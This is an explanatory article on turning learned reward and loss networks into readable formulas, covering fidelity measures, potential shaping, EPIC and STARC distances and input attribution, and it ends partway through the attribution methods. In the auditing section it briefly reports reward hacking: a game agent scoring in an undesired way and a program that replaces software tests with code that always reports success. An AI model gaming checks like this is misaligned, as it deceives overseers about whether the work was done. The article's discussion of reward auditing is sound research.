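# Distilling learned reward and loss networks into readable formulas

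## Learned reward and loss networks, and why people try to read them

In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more of it. A programmer usually writes the rule that produces the reward, but researchers have also used automatic searches to find it. Such a search often produces a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights. A reward network maps what the program observes or does to a reward. A loss network maps quantities from the program's learning to an error that the program then reduces. Either network may work well even though nobody can say what it encourages. Distilling the network (the teacher) means finding a short, readable equation or program (the extracted formula) that can replace it.

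### A small foraging world

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) built a simulated world small enough to illustrate all the basic terms. Barriers divide a 6×6 grid into four rooms, with food in one corner and water in another. These locations change between simulated lives but not within one. The agent, meaning the program that acts, can move in four directions, eat or drink. Eating ends its hunger for one time step. Drinking ends its thirst, which then returns with probability 0.1 on each later step. The agent cannot eat while it is thirsty.

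The state is the full situation at one moment: where the agent is, whether it is hungry and whether it is thirsty. The observation is the part of the state the agent sees. In this world the two are the same, but if the agent could see only the neighbouring squares, its observation would contain less information than the state. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

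An agent that looked only at its next reward would never cross the grid for food, so the quantity it maximises is the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and Singh and colleagues set it to 0.99, so a meal worth 1 that comes after a delay of five steps counts for 0.99⁵, or about 0.951. The value of a state is the expected return from it under the current policy. Suppose the agent's policy is equally likely to walk straight to the food, for a return of 0.951, or to step the wrong way first and arrive two steps later, for a return of 0.932. Counting only this one meal, the value of the agent's state is the average of the two, about 0.942. The advantage of an action is the expected return after taking it minus the value of the state, which is about +0.009 for the right step and −0.009 for the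 wrong one. Many learning methods work by making actions with a positive advantage more probable.

### Two nested loops

The forager uses Q-learning, which estimates the return to expect after each action in each state and corrects the estimate at every step. This learning process is the inner loop, and the agent is called the learner. An outer search runs around this loop and changes the reward. Singh and colleagues used the simplest kind of search, listing 3,240 possible rewards, each a table with one number for every combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. For each table, they ran new learners for 75,000 time steps in newly drawn worlds and counted the steps without hunger. The outer search used this count, called the fitness, to measure success. The learner received only the numbers in the table as its reward.

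Nobody can try every setting of a network with thousands of weights. Nolfi and Floreano (1999) pointed out in *Learning and Evolution* that evolution is further handicapped because it gets only a single number for a learner's whole life, while the learner gets feedback through its sensors throughout.

Evolution strategies accept the handicap and treat the inner loop as a black box. Write η for the weights of the reward or loss network and F(η) for the fitness of a learner that trains with it. The search draws n random perturbations ε₁, …, εₙ from a standard normal distribution and trains a separate learner with each altered network η + σεᵢ, where σ sets the size of the alteration. It then estimates the direction of improvement as

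∇F ≈ (1/nσ) Σᵢ F(η + σεᵢ) εᵢ

Perturbations that produce fitter learners count for more in the sum, so the weights move towards them. The method needs no derivatives of the learning process and can score a learner over its complete lifetime, but every step requires n complete training runs. Genetic algorithms are similar but don't estimate a gradient. Midler and Vazquez (2026) describe them as scoring a population of networks, then creating the next generation by adding noise to the weights of the best performers.

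Meta-gradients open the box. A learner with parameters θ takes a step θ′ = θ + αg(θ, η), where α is the step size and g is the direction that the reward or loss network induces. Since θ′ depends on η, the chain rule gives the effect of a small change in η on the updated learner's fitness:

dF(θ′)/dη = α (∂g/∂η)ᵀ ∇F(θ′)

In *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, Dabney and Barto (2010) computed this kind of gradient for a reward function from a trajectory of experience. The full calculation becomes infeasible over thousands of updates, so in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) cut it off after a fixed number of updates and trained a second network to estimate the success still to come. This allows the reward to be improved many times within one agent's lifetime, but effects that appear after the cutoff influence the outer search only through that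 estimate.

Both methods score a network only by the learners it produces. Any feature of its output that doesn't affect learning can therefore take any value, and a reader who finds meaning in that value is mistaken.

### The best reward can differ from the objective

Singh and colleagues stated the general problem as follows. Take an agent A, a set of rewards that it could use, a distribution of environments and a fitness function F. The optimal reward is

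r* = the reward r that maximises the expected value of F(h)

where h is the history of A's life as it learns from r in an environment drawn from the distribution. The agent's learning algorithm sits inside this definition. An agent that could act perfectly for any reward might as well take the fitness as its reward. A limited one may do better with something else, and Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, built their case for separately designed internal rewards on that point.

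Fitness in the foraging world counts only steps without hunger, yet the best of the 3,240 tables also responds to thirst:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent receives 0.04 less reward per step when it is also thirsty. Every reward table that beat the best table that ignored thirst had a penalty of this kind, and fitness peaked sharply when the penalty was near 0.04. Some other tables kept agents free of thirst much more often, but those agents did not eat often enough.

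Four numbers are about as readable as a reward can get, but they can still be misread. For example, a reader could wrongly conclude from the bottom row that the agent enjoys thirst once it has eaten. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and its hunger returns a step later, so it receives the 1.0 only if it becomes thirsty on that same step, which happens at about one meal in ten. Putting 0.55 in both cells would leave the expected reward for a meal unchanged. Singh and colleagues ignored this row when they calculated the thirst penalty because the agent is rarely in those states.

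The top row may also encourage exploration. Tables that gave a positive reward for being fed and zero for everything else did very poorly, and Singh and colleagues suspect this is because the learner's estimates begin near zero. If ordinary steps give a slightly negative reward, untried actions look better than tried ones, so the agent explores. Without negative rewards, it lacks that incentive. If so, reading −0.05 as "hunger is unpleasant" would overlook that the value partly serves to make this particular learner explore.

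### Ackley and Littman's evaluation networks

Researchers were evolving what agents learn from before the problem was stated formally. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1992, often cited as 1991), Ackley and Littman asked whether learning could occur with natural selection as the only feedback. Their simulated creatures lived among plants, carnivores, trees and walls, and each had two networks. The action network chose the creature's movements and changed during its life. The evaluation network was inherited, stayed fixed for life, and turned the creature's inputs into one number for how good its situation was. If the number rose after an action, learning made that action more likely. Learning and evolution together produced surviving populations more successfully than either did alone.

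The reward in this scheme is the change in evaluation from one step to the next, E(xₜ) − E(xₜ₋₁), where E is the evaluation and x is the input. Without discounting, these rewards sum over a lifetime to the last evaluation minus the first (the simplest case of potential shaping), so they would give a far-sighted learner little guidance. They guide these creatures because each action is credited only with the change that immediately follows it.

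Turning the evolved weights into a formula requires knowing how the networks' inputs were coded, because the same weight has a different effect under a different coding. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the world in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* and found that the original chapter gave no formal description of the inputs, no learning rates and few other settings. Each network in their rebuild receives 28 numbers. Six for each of four directions code the nearness of an empty cell, wall, plant, tree, carnivore or fellow agent, and the other four are health, energy, whether the creature is in a tree, and a constant. An object in the next cell gives 1, an object four cells away gives 0.5, and anything farther gives 0. A weight of −2 on "carnivore to the north" would therefore subtract 2 when the carnivore is in the next cell,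 1 when it is four cells away, and nothing when it is farther.

The size of the evaluations can be just as uninformative. The learning rule that Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo give for their rule-based agents uses only the sign of the change in evaluation. Two evaluation networks that rank all situations in the same order would therefore produce identical learning, even if their values were far apart.

It is also unclear how much these inherited goals contain. Over 4,000 trials in the rebuild, populations of neural agents with both evolution and learning lasted 1,075 steps on average, those that learned but inherited nothing lasted 1,015, and those with fixed weights lasted 905. Inheritance added about 60 steps, and some of that gain may come from the action network's inherited starting weights. The trials stopped at 2,000 steps, which gave evolution little time. Still, it makes sense to measure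 what a network contributes before trying to read it.

Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, had a different reservation about the original evaluation network. It received the creature's health and energy as inputs, and those two quantities determine which creatures reproduce and which die, so rather little was left to evolve. They made the task harder by using worlds with sixteen states, which the agents received as binary codes that didn't indicate which features mattered for fitness. Where evolution succeeded, the evaluations were fairly accurate but tended to contain systematic distortions. These often improved behaviour by making important features easier to learn or by encoding a useful strategy. An extracted formula that smoothed them away as errors could look more sensible than the network it came from but work less well.

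### Reward networks, loss networks and reward models

Ackley and Littman's creatures and the thirsty forager learned from signals that contained information about their world. Other learned signals contain no such information, and some do not come from an outer search.

| Network | Input | Output | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward network | Observations, sometimes also actions and past events | The reward | Outer search |
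| Loss network | The learner's own quantities, such as action probabilities and advantages | A loss, or a target for the next update | Outer search |
| Reward model | Observations, behaviour or text | A score that serves as the reward | Supervised training on labels |

For the forager, a reward network would take in "hungry, thirsty, column 2, row 5" and return −0.05. A loss network would take in, for example, "the agent chose this action with probability 0.2, and its advantage was +0.5" and return a number that determines how strongly to reinforce the choice. Its inputs don't include food, water or the grid. DiscoRL, an update rule that Google DeepMind researchers obtained with meta-gradients, is of this type. A formula for a loss network can use the same variables in every environment, although their scale may vary, whereas a formula for a reward network has to use one environment's codes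 and can reflect their quirks.

A reward model is a network trained to fit labels that people or programs have given to examples, for instance by choosing the better of two behaviours. Much of the evidence about reading learned rewards comes from reward models, partly because the labels provide a check that an evolved network lacks. That evidence has to be applied cautiously to rewards found by an outer search, such as evolution. Training pushes a reward model towards the right score for each example, but an evolved reward only has to produce successful learners, so its individual values can be as odd as the 1.0 for being fed and thirsty.

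### What a readable version is for

Biologists and cognitive scientists would like to compare evolved rewards with the drives of animals. Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, made that comparison easy by fixing the form of the reward in advance and letting only four weights evolve:

r = w_eat · (food eaten) + 0.01 w_act · (effort) + 0.1 w_prey · (nearness of prey) + 0.1 w_pred · (nearness of a predator)

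Newborns inherit these weights but must learn all their behaviour from scratch. For a prey animal, a negative w_pred looks like fear. It dominated in three of five runs under the default conditions. In the other two, most prey evolved a positive reward for the sight of a predator, together with a strong reward for the sight of other prey. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that living in groups protected these prey in place of fear. One run supports this, because its prey had split into a lineage that kept to larger groups and a more solitary one that turned away more strongly from predators. So even when a weight is labelled, deciding whether it represents fear requires checking a second weight and watching the animals. In settings like that of *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024), the behaviour that survival requires may also change considerably over time. If the reward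 changes with it, any formula describes the reward only at one point in time.

Engineers have a more practical motive. They want to audit a reward before an agent trains on it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes the usual worry that designers find it hard to specify their preferences exactly, so the agent optimises an approximate proxy. *Reward Function Design* gives two examples, a boat in the game Coast Runners that earns a high score in an undesired way, and a reward for passing software tests, which a program can earn by replacing the tests with code that always reports success. An auditor might spot such a loophole by reading a written reward, but has to check a network with test runs, which cover only the situations somebody thought to try. An extracted formula lets the auditor work out which inputs give the largest reward, including combinations that never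 arose in training, provided the formula still agrees with the network on those inputs.

The remaining reason to read a learned reward is to reuse it. Zheng and colleagues found that learned rewards could carry over to new kinds of agent and to changed dynamics where transferred policies did not. But an optimal reward is by definition optimal for one agent and one way of learning. In the foraging table, the extra penalty for thirst should help many learners because it reflects a fact about the world, that thirsty agents cannot eat. The small penalty for every hungry step may help only a learner whose estimates start near zero. With the formula written out, an engineer who builds a different agent can keep the thirst penalty and test again whether the hunger penalty helps.

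## Deciding what the readable version must preserve

Anyone who replaces a learned reward or loss network with a formula has to decide whether the formula should match the network's outputs, the behaviour that those outputs make optimal, or the results of training on them. A formula can do almost perfectly on one of these and fail completely on another.

### Three kinds of fidelity

Call the teacher R and the extracted formula R̂. Output fidelity is how closely R̂ reproduces the numbers from R on a stated set of inputs. The usual measure is

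R² = 1 − Σ(R − R̂)² / Σ(R − mean of R)²

with both sums taken over that set. A perfect match gives 1, always guessing the mean gives 0, and anything worse than that is negative. An R² means little unless the inputs are stated, because a formula may fit the situations that trained agents visit and miss badly on those that beginners visit.

Behavioural fidelity is whether R and R̂ make the same policies optimal. In a small world, one can compute the optimal policies for both and compare them. In a larger one, the practical measure is regret:

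regret = J(π_R) − J(π_R̂)

Here π_R and π_R̂ are the best policies found for the teacher and for the formula, and J is the expected return under the teacher. The result holds only for the environment it was measured in. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks A first, C second and B last. The agent goes to A under either ranking. If A becomes unreachable, the learned reward sends the agent to C, the user's last choice. A stricter test therefore checks whether the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

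Training fidelity is whether learners trained with R̂ turn out like learners trained with R. Measuring it means training them. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, used a protocol that suits this purpose: freeze the reward, train a new agent from random starting weights, and score it by a separate measure of success. To test a formula, one trains a group of learners on the teacher and another on the formula, and scores both by the fitness that the outer search used. A third group, trained without the teacher's help, provides a baseline F₀:

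share of the benefit kept = (F with formula − F₀) / (F with teacher − F₀)

When the teacher contributes little, a formula's score is hard to interpret without a baseline. In the rebuilt Ackley and Littman world, populations lasted almost as long without inherited evaluations as with them, so a formula that did nothing would still reach 94% of the teacher's score.

McKinney and colleagues also found a reason to test with new learners. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, they trained each reward model on comparisons between stretches of an agent's behaviour while that agent learned from the model. When the agent trained for longer between rounds of data collection, it performed better, but new agents trained on the finished reward performed worse. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the data came to consist mostly of good running, so it poorly determined the reward for a beginner's clumsy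 movements. A formula fitted only to data from trained learners could fail in the same way.

### The same behaviour from misleading numbers

An example world has two ordinary states, A and B, and a goal G that ends the episode. The discount γ is 0.9, and the only reward is 1 for entering G. Potential shaping gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from state s to state s′. Here, Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 5 and Φ(G) = 0.

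| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 |
| B to G | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −4 |
| Stay in B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 |
| B to A | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 |

The shaped reward leads to the same behaviour as the original, even though the shaped column suggests that the agent likes B and dislikes the goal. The return for walking from A to G is still 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9. Staying in B for ever returns −0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = −5, which is 1 worse than the −4 for going to the goal. The original reward gives the same margin, 1 against 0. So a formula that gives a reward of 1 for entering G has perfect behavioural fidelity to the shaped teacher, although its R² on the two moves from A to G is −0.25 and its correlation with the teacher there is −1.

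Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved the general result in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Over an episode of T steps, the added terms cancel in pairs and leave only the two ends:

Σ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

In an endless task the first term on the right shrinks to zero, and in an episode that ends it is zero if the final state has potential zero. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return changes by this same amount, so the policies keep their order. The slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) show that the expected return after any action in s also falls by Φ(s), whatever policy the agent follows. The value of the state falls by the same amount, so the advantage of each action does not change.

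Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also leaves the order of policies alone. Two rewards therefore count as equivalent if

R₂(s, a, s′) = λR₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with λ > 0

Ng and colleagues showed that any addition to the reward other than potential shaping can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. Klassen illustrates this with a bicycle ride in which each step has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. If each step towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, a step forward and a step back together earn 2 − 1 = 1, so without discounting the rider does best by going back and forth for ever. Potential shaping would prevent this by subtracting 3 for the step back.

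The condition on final states is easy to overlook. If G had potential −10 in the small world above, entering it would give a reward of 1 − 9 − 5 = −13, and waiting in B, which gives −5, would be better. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that the condition also covers episodes that a time limit cuts short. Before discarding part of a teacher as shaping, a reader has to check what reward it gives at the end of an episode.

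Large differences in output can thus be harmless. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) reports a reward model whose outputs in a changed gridworld were far from the true reward, though policies trained on the model and on the true reward earned almost the same return.

### A good fit that loses the purpose

The opposite failure is more dangerous because the numbers look good. Suppose a teacher outputs 10x, plus 1 whenever the agent reaches a goal, where x is noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 that the agent cannot influence. The agent reaches the goal in 1% of transitions and then starts over, so the task never ends.

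The noise term has a variance of 100/12, or about 8.33, and the goal term has a variance of 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01. The formula 10x therefore has an R² of about 0.999, but it removes every incentive because every policy receives an average of 5 per step. The formula "5, plus 1 at the goal" has perfect behavioural fidelity and an R² of about 0.001.

R² weights each part of a reward by how much it varies, but a policy depends only on the parts that its actions can change. Those parts are often rare events, such as reaching a goal or dying, which contribute little variance. Collecting more data of the same kind would not help, because each part's share of the variance would stay the same. It is better to average the teacher's output over everything the agent cannot influence before fitting a formula. In this example, averaging removes the noise and leaves 5 plus the probability of reaching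 the goal.

### What matters in a loss network

Output fidelity is misleading for loss networks too, for a different reason. A learner never uses the value of its loss. It uses the slope, which tells it how to change its weights θ. If p is the probability that the policy gave to the chosen action, the chain rule gives

∇L = (∂L/∂p) ∇p

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. Take the simple loss L = −A log p, where A is the advantage. For p = 0.2 and A = 0.5, the loss is about 0.80 and its slope is −0.5/0.2 = −2.5, so a step downhill makes the action more probable. Adding 100 changes the loss to 100.80 and leaves the slope at −2.5. Adding 3A² also changes nothing, provided the learner treats the advantage as a fixed number. Neither addition affects training, but either could ruin the R² of a correct formula.

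A formula that fits the loss closely can also have the wrong slope. For example, −A log p + 0.01 sin(1000p) is never more than 0.01 from the true loss, but its slope can be wrong by as much as 10. At p = 0.2 the slope is about +2.4, so a learner using this formula would make a good action less likely.

It is therefore natural to compare gradients by feeding the same batch of experience to the teacher and the formula, computing the change each would make to θ, and reporting the angle between the two changes and the ratio of their lengths. Batches should come from early and late in training, because probabilities and advantages have different ranges at each stage. The ratio matters because doubling a loss doubles the step in plain gradient descent, whereas doubling a reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Networks that output a target need separate treatment. If a learner minimizes (y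 − target)², where y is its prediction, the slope with respect to y is 2(y − target), so adding a constant to the target shifts every update.

A loss network doesn't rank policies directly. Its closest equivalent to an optimal policy is one where the average update is zero. Two losses can share these policies but differ in how quickly a learner reaches them, or whether it reaches them at all. Comparing the formula's gradients with the network's is therefore a useful early check, but the decisive test is how closely training with the formula matches training with the network.

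### Distances that allow for shaping

For rewards, researchers have built measures that remove shaping and scale before comparing. Gleave and colleagues call theirs EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first puts each reward into a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capitals S, S′ and A stand for states and actions drawn at random, and E is the average over those draws. If shaping raises Φ(s), the first term on the right falls and −R(s, A, S′) rises by the same amount, so the potential cancels. The same happens for Φ(s′). EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions and turns it into a distance,

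D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

which runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones. Gleave and colleagues tried it on a 3×3 grid with a reward that pays only at the goal and a shaped, rescaled version that looks quite different. The distance was 0. Two other rewards had the same optimal policy as long as every move succeeded, but EPIC put them 0.27 apart. One of them includes a cliff, and if the agent can slip, its best policy takes a detour.

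The set of transitions matters here as much as it does for R². Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward in a maze except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Agents trained on Mirage got a return of −30.4, against −5.19 for those trained on the true reward. Yet the EPIC distance between the two rewards was only 0.00005 on transitions from an expert and 0.017 on transitions from random movement. Only a mixture of the two included enough transitions near the spot, and it gave a distance of 0.397.

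EPIC also needs outputs for moves that cannot happen. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) count at least 10,000 pairs of start and end states in a 10×10 grid, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of those transitions. They designed a distance that works better when data cover few transitions. A person distilling a network can compute its output for all 10,000 pairs, but the outer search never tested most of those outputs. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) warn that a learned reward's outputs for impossible moves are inaccurate because such moves are outside its training data.

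The noisy teacher exposes a different weakness, which is that EPIC does not average out noise. If the goal term depends only on where the agent arrives, the teacher's distance from 10x is about 0.017, while its distance from the correct formula is about 0.69, close to the 0.71 between two unrelated rewards. Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits the regret, but the limit grows with the size of the rewards. With a discount of 0.9, the limit here is at least 16, although all the goals an agent could ever reach are together worth no more than 10.

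STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, solves this problem. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, start from the fact that if the workings of the environment are fixed, one can also move reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the order of policies, so long as the average stays the same. One of their standard forms removes this freedom along with shaping:

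c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s)

Here S′ is the next state the environment produces, and V is the value of a state under some fixed policy, such as one that acts at random. The result is the advantage of each action under that policy. To compare two reward functions, STARC divides each one's advantages by their overall size, which removes scale, and then measures the distance between the two rescaled results.

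For the noisy teacher, the formula 10x gives every action an advantage of 0. Its STARC distance from the teacher is 1, out of a maximum of 2, while the formula "1 at the goal" has a distance of 0. Skalse and colleagues proved that the STARC distance between two rewards is zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order, and that it gives upper and lower bounds on regret. In an experiment with 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random worlds, STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

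This method requires computing or estimating V, which Nyanhongo and colleagues consider too slow for large problems. Estimates can also be poor. Skalse and colleagues compared a reward with a shaped copy of itself in Reacher, a simulated robot arm. The true distance was 0, but the estimate was 0.90. A random reward scored 1.38 and the exact opposite of the original scored 1.71, so the order was right, but nobody could have told from the copy's score alone that it was equivalent. In a continuous environment, it is sensible to include a shaped copy of the teacher in the comparison to see what score a perfect formula would get.

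### Simplifying a reward before reading it

If many rewards are equivalent, a reader can choose the easiest one. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, turned this idea into a method. It searches for the reward r′ with the lowest cost J among all those that differ from the original r only by potential shaping:

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with Φ chosen to minimise J(r′)

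The potential can be a small neural network trained by gradient descent, and the original reward can be any function that returns a number. Minimising the average of |r′| or of log(1 + |r′|), where r′ is the shaped reward, favours rewards that are mostly zero. Minimising the average change in r′ from one step to the next favours smooth rewards.

Jenner and Gleave first tested their method on simple rewards on a 10×10 grid, which they disguised by shaping. One reward gave 1 at a goal in the corner, and another favoured a particular path to it. Even when random potentials made the rewards unreadable, minimising either kind of cost recovered something close to the original. The method also worked on mountain car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. It recovered the true reward exactly, up to a constant, after two simple kinds of shaping, and greatly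 simplified the reward after a more complicated kind.

Rewards learned from data were harder to simplify. On the grid, those learned from comparisons remained very noisy after simplification, although the goal was somewhat easier to see. Those learned from demonstrations were further from the true reward, and shaping could not remove the difference. In mountain car, the learned rewards became much simpler but kept some noise. Jenner and Gleave think this noise shows real errors in the learned rewards, because the method had removed pure shaping so well. The method is therefore useful even when the result is noisy, since what shaping cannot remove may affect behaviour.

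Which reward is simplest still depends on how simplicity is measured and which transitions are included. In the world of A, B and G, suppose the measure covers only the two moves on the path from A to G. With the state values as potentials, 0.9 for A and 1 for B, the reward becomes 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 for the move from A to B and 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 for the move from B to G. The simplified reward then no longer shows that the move to G originally earned 1.

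Counting the moves that waste time (staying put or going back to A) prevents this, but the same potentials then give rewards of −0.09, −0.1 and −0.19 for those moves and 0 for reaching the goal. Their absolute values add up to 0.38, less than the original's 1, so minimizing the cost |r′| favors a reward that is zero at the goal and negative for delay. Both versions are correct, but a reader who sees only one may mistake its form for a fact about the teacher. Jenner and Gleave therefore recommend showing the results of several cost functions.

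### When the shaping is the discovery

Simplifying a reward that an outer search has found may also make it harder to learn from. Shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged but affects how fast a learner finds it, and Jenner and Gleave acknowledge that an equivalent reward can be easier or harder to learn from. The outer search scores learners that have limited time, so it may have chosen the reward only because they learn quickly from it.

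Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for a learner of the forager's type, shaping the reward with a potential Φ produces the same updates as leaving the reward alone and adding Φ(s) to the learner's initial estimates for state s. Shaping thus works like prior knowledge about which states are good. Experience eventually supersedes that knowledge, but the learner's life may be too short for this to happen.

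Adding a constant to the reward can determine whether an agent learns a task in the time available. Müller and Kudenko trained Q-learning agents on a grid with a potential based on the distance to the goal, and shifted that potential to add a constant b to the reward for every step before the goal. The shift changes neither the optimal policy nor the potential's ranking of states. When the task itself gave reward only at the goal, agents learned it within 250,000 steps only if b matched their initial Q-value estimates. With a discount of 0.95 and initial estimates of 1, the matching value of b was 0.05.

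Adding 0.05 to every entry in the thirsty forager's best reward table, for example, would raise the worst state's reward to 0 and the others to 0.04, 0.55 and 1.05. The optimal policy would stay the same and the table would look tidier, but it would no longer contain the negative rewards that Singh and colleagues suspect made the learner explore.

*EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) is the extreme case, because it used evolution strategies to search only for shaping. Each candidate was a potential, and its fitness was the area under the learner's training curve, so a potential scored well if learners improved early. After 300 generations with 64 candidates each, simulated walking robots learned faster with the evolved potential than without it. The evolved potential also did as well as or better than one taken from a strong agent's value estimates. Sapora and colleagues suggest that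 those estimates are accurate only in states the strong agent visits, while the evolved potential also helps agents early in training. The evolved potential is equivalent to a reward of zero by the standards of EPIC, STARC or Jenner and Gleave, so simplifying it by those standards would delete all of it.

Shaping does not always matter this much, so whether a given teacher depends on it has to be measured. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports only marginal gains in learning speed for a humanoid robot. The problem is also not limited to automatic search. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* describes human experts who adjust rewards by hand partly to make agents learn faster.

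Jenner and Gleave's method yields the potential as well as the simplified reward, so one can test whether the shaping matters by training some learners on the teacher and others on the simplified reward alone. If both groups reach the same fitness at the same speed, the shaping didn't help and the short formula is enough. If the second group falls behind, the potential needs its own formula. The simplified reward then describes what the agent ends up pursuing, and the potential describes how the teacher helps it learn to do so.

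### Choosing a test for each purpose

A biologist who compares an evolved reward with an animal's drives is usually making a claim about how the agent trades one thing off against another. The formula therefore needs behavioural fidelity in the strict sense, which compares the order of all policies, because trade-offs show up in choices between second-best options. The sign of a single output is poor evidence, as the −4 for entering the goal showed. If the environment can be simulated, STARC is the better distance. The biologist can also change the environment, for example by moving the food or blocking the best route, and check whether agents trained on the formula and on the teacher still make the same choices. A claim that a drive helps young animals learn also requires training fidelity.

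An auditor needs to find rare inputs with large rewards. An average over ordinary behaviour, whether R² or EPIC, can miss them, as it did with Mirage. The auditor should therefore measure behavioural fidelity on a broad mixture of transitions from beginners, experts and random movement, then search deliberately for inputs where the teacher gives a much higher reward than the formula, after allowing for shaping. Even one such input makes the formula an unsafe guide to the teacher, however good the average. Training fidelity matters less if the agent will train on the teacher itself, though the resulting policy is still worth watching for rewards that the formula failed to predict.

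If the formula will be reused for training, training fidelity is the only sufficient standard. The test should train new learners of the kind that will use the formula, from several random starts, with as much experience as they will have in practice. If these learners differ from the one used in the outer search, it is worth also testing the simplified reward without its potential, because shaping that suited the old learner's initial estimates may hinder the new one.

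## Finding which inputs and concepts the network uses

A learned network often has far more inputs than anyone would want as variables in a formula. The creatures in the rebuilt Ackley and Littman world had 28, and a reward network for a video game may take in thousands of pixels. Attribution narrows the list by estimating how much each input contributes to the output. Researchers use probes to look for quantities that the network computes from its inputs, such as the chance of a large reward in the next few seconds.

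### Choosing the number to explain

Attribution can explain any number that a network produces, but the raw output of a reward or loss network is often the wrong number to explain. In the world of A, B and G, the shaped reward for moving from B to G was −4, the sum of −5 for leaving B and +1 for entering G. Most attribution methods would rank "leaving B" above "entering G", even though the −5 comes from a potential that has no effect on the optimal policy. Removing the potential before attribution leaves only the +1.

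For a loss network, an attribution should explain the slope that the learner follows. In the earlier example, adding 3A² to the loss −A log p had no effect on training, so an attribution of the slope leaves that term out. But if one sets A to 0 and measures the drop in the loss itself, the term accounts for almost half of the drop when p = 0.2 and A = 0.5.

### Methods for inputs, from cheap to expensive

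The method that needs the least compute is the input gradient, ∂R/∂xᵢ, which is how fast the output R changes with input xᵢ. One backward pass gives the gradient for every input. Multiplying each gradient by its input's typical spread makes inputs in different units comparable. When there are very few inputs, one can plot the gradient over the whole input range, as researchers did for the learned drift function behind Discovered Policy Optimisation.

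Gradients can miss very important inputs. Many reward networks end in a tanh, which squeezes the output between −1 and 1. If R = tanh(3x), the reward at x = 1 is 0.995, but the gradient there is only 0.03. The input looks unimportant because it has already raised the reward almost to its maximum.

Occlusion replaces one input with a baseline value bᵢ and measures the change:

oᵢ = R(x) − R(x with xᵢ replaced by bᵢ)

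This takes one extra evaluation per input, so a network with 28 inputs needs 29 in all. The result depends on the baseline. In the rebuilt world, setting "carnivore to the north" to 0 describes a creature with no carnivore nearby, but setting health to 0 describes one that is about to die. Drawing the replacement from another real situation and averaging over many draws is often better.

Integrated gradients deal with the tanh problem by adding up gradients along a straight line from the baseline b to the actual input x:

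IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂R/∂xᵢ(b + t(x − b)) dt

In practice, a sum over perhaps 100 points approximates the integral. The credits add up to R(x) − R(b), so with a baseline of 0, the single input of tanh(3x) now gets the full 0.995 at x = 1.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Start with every input at its baseline and switch them to their actual values one at a time in a random order, noting how much each switch changes the output. An input's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

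φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [R(S ∪ {i}) − R(S)]

Here n is the number of inputs, S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out i, and R(S) is the output when only the inputs in S have their actual values. These credits also add up to R(x) − R(b). An exact calculation for 28 inputs requires 2²⁸ (about 268 million) evaluations, so people usually sample a few hundred orderings of the inputs instead.

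The most expensive method is to delete an input, repeat the outer search and compare the fitness:

loss from removal = F(search with all inputs) − F(search without input i)

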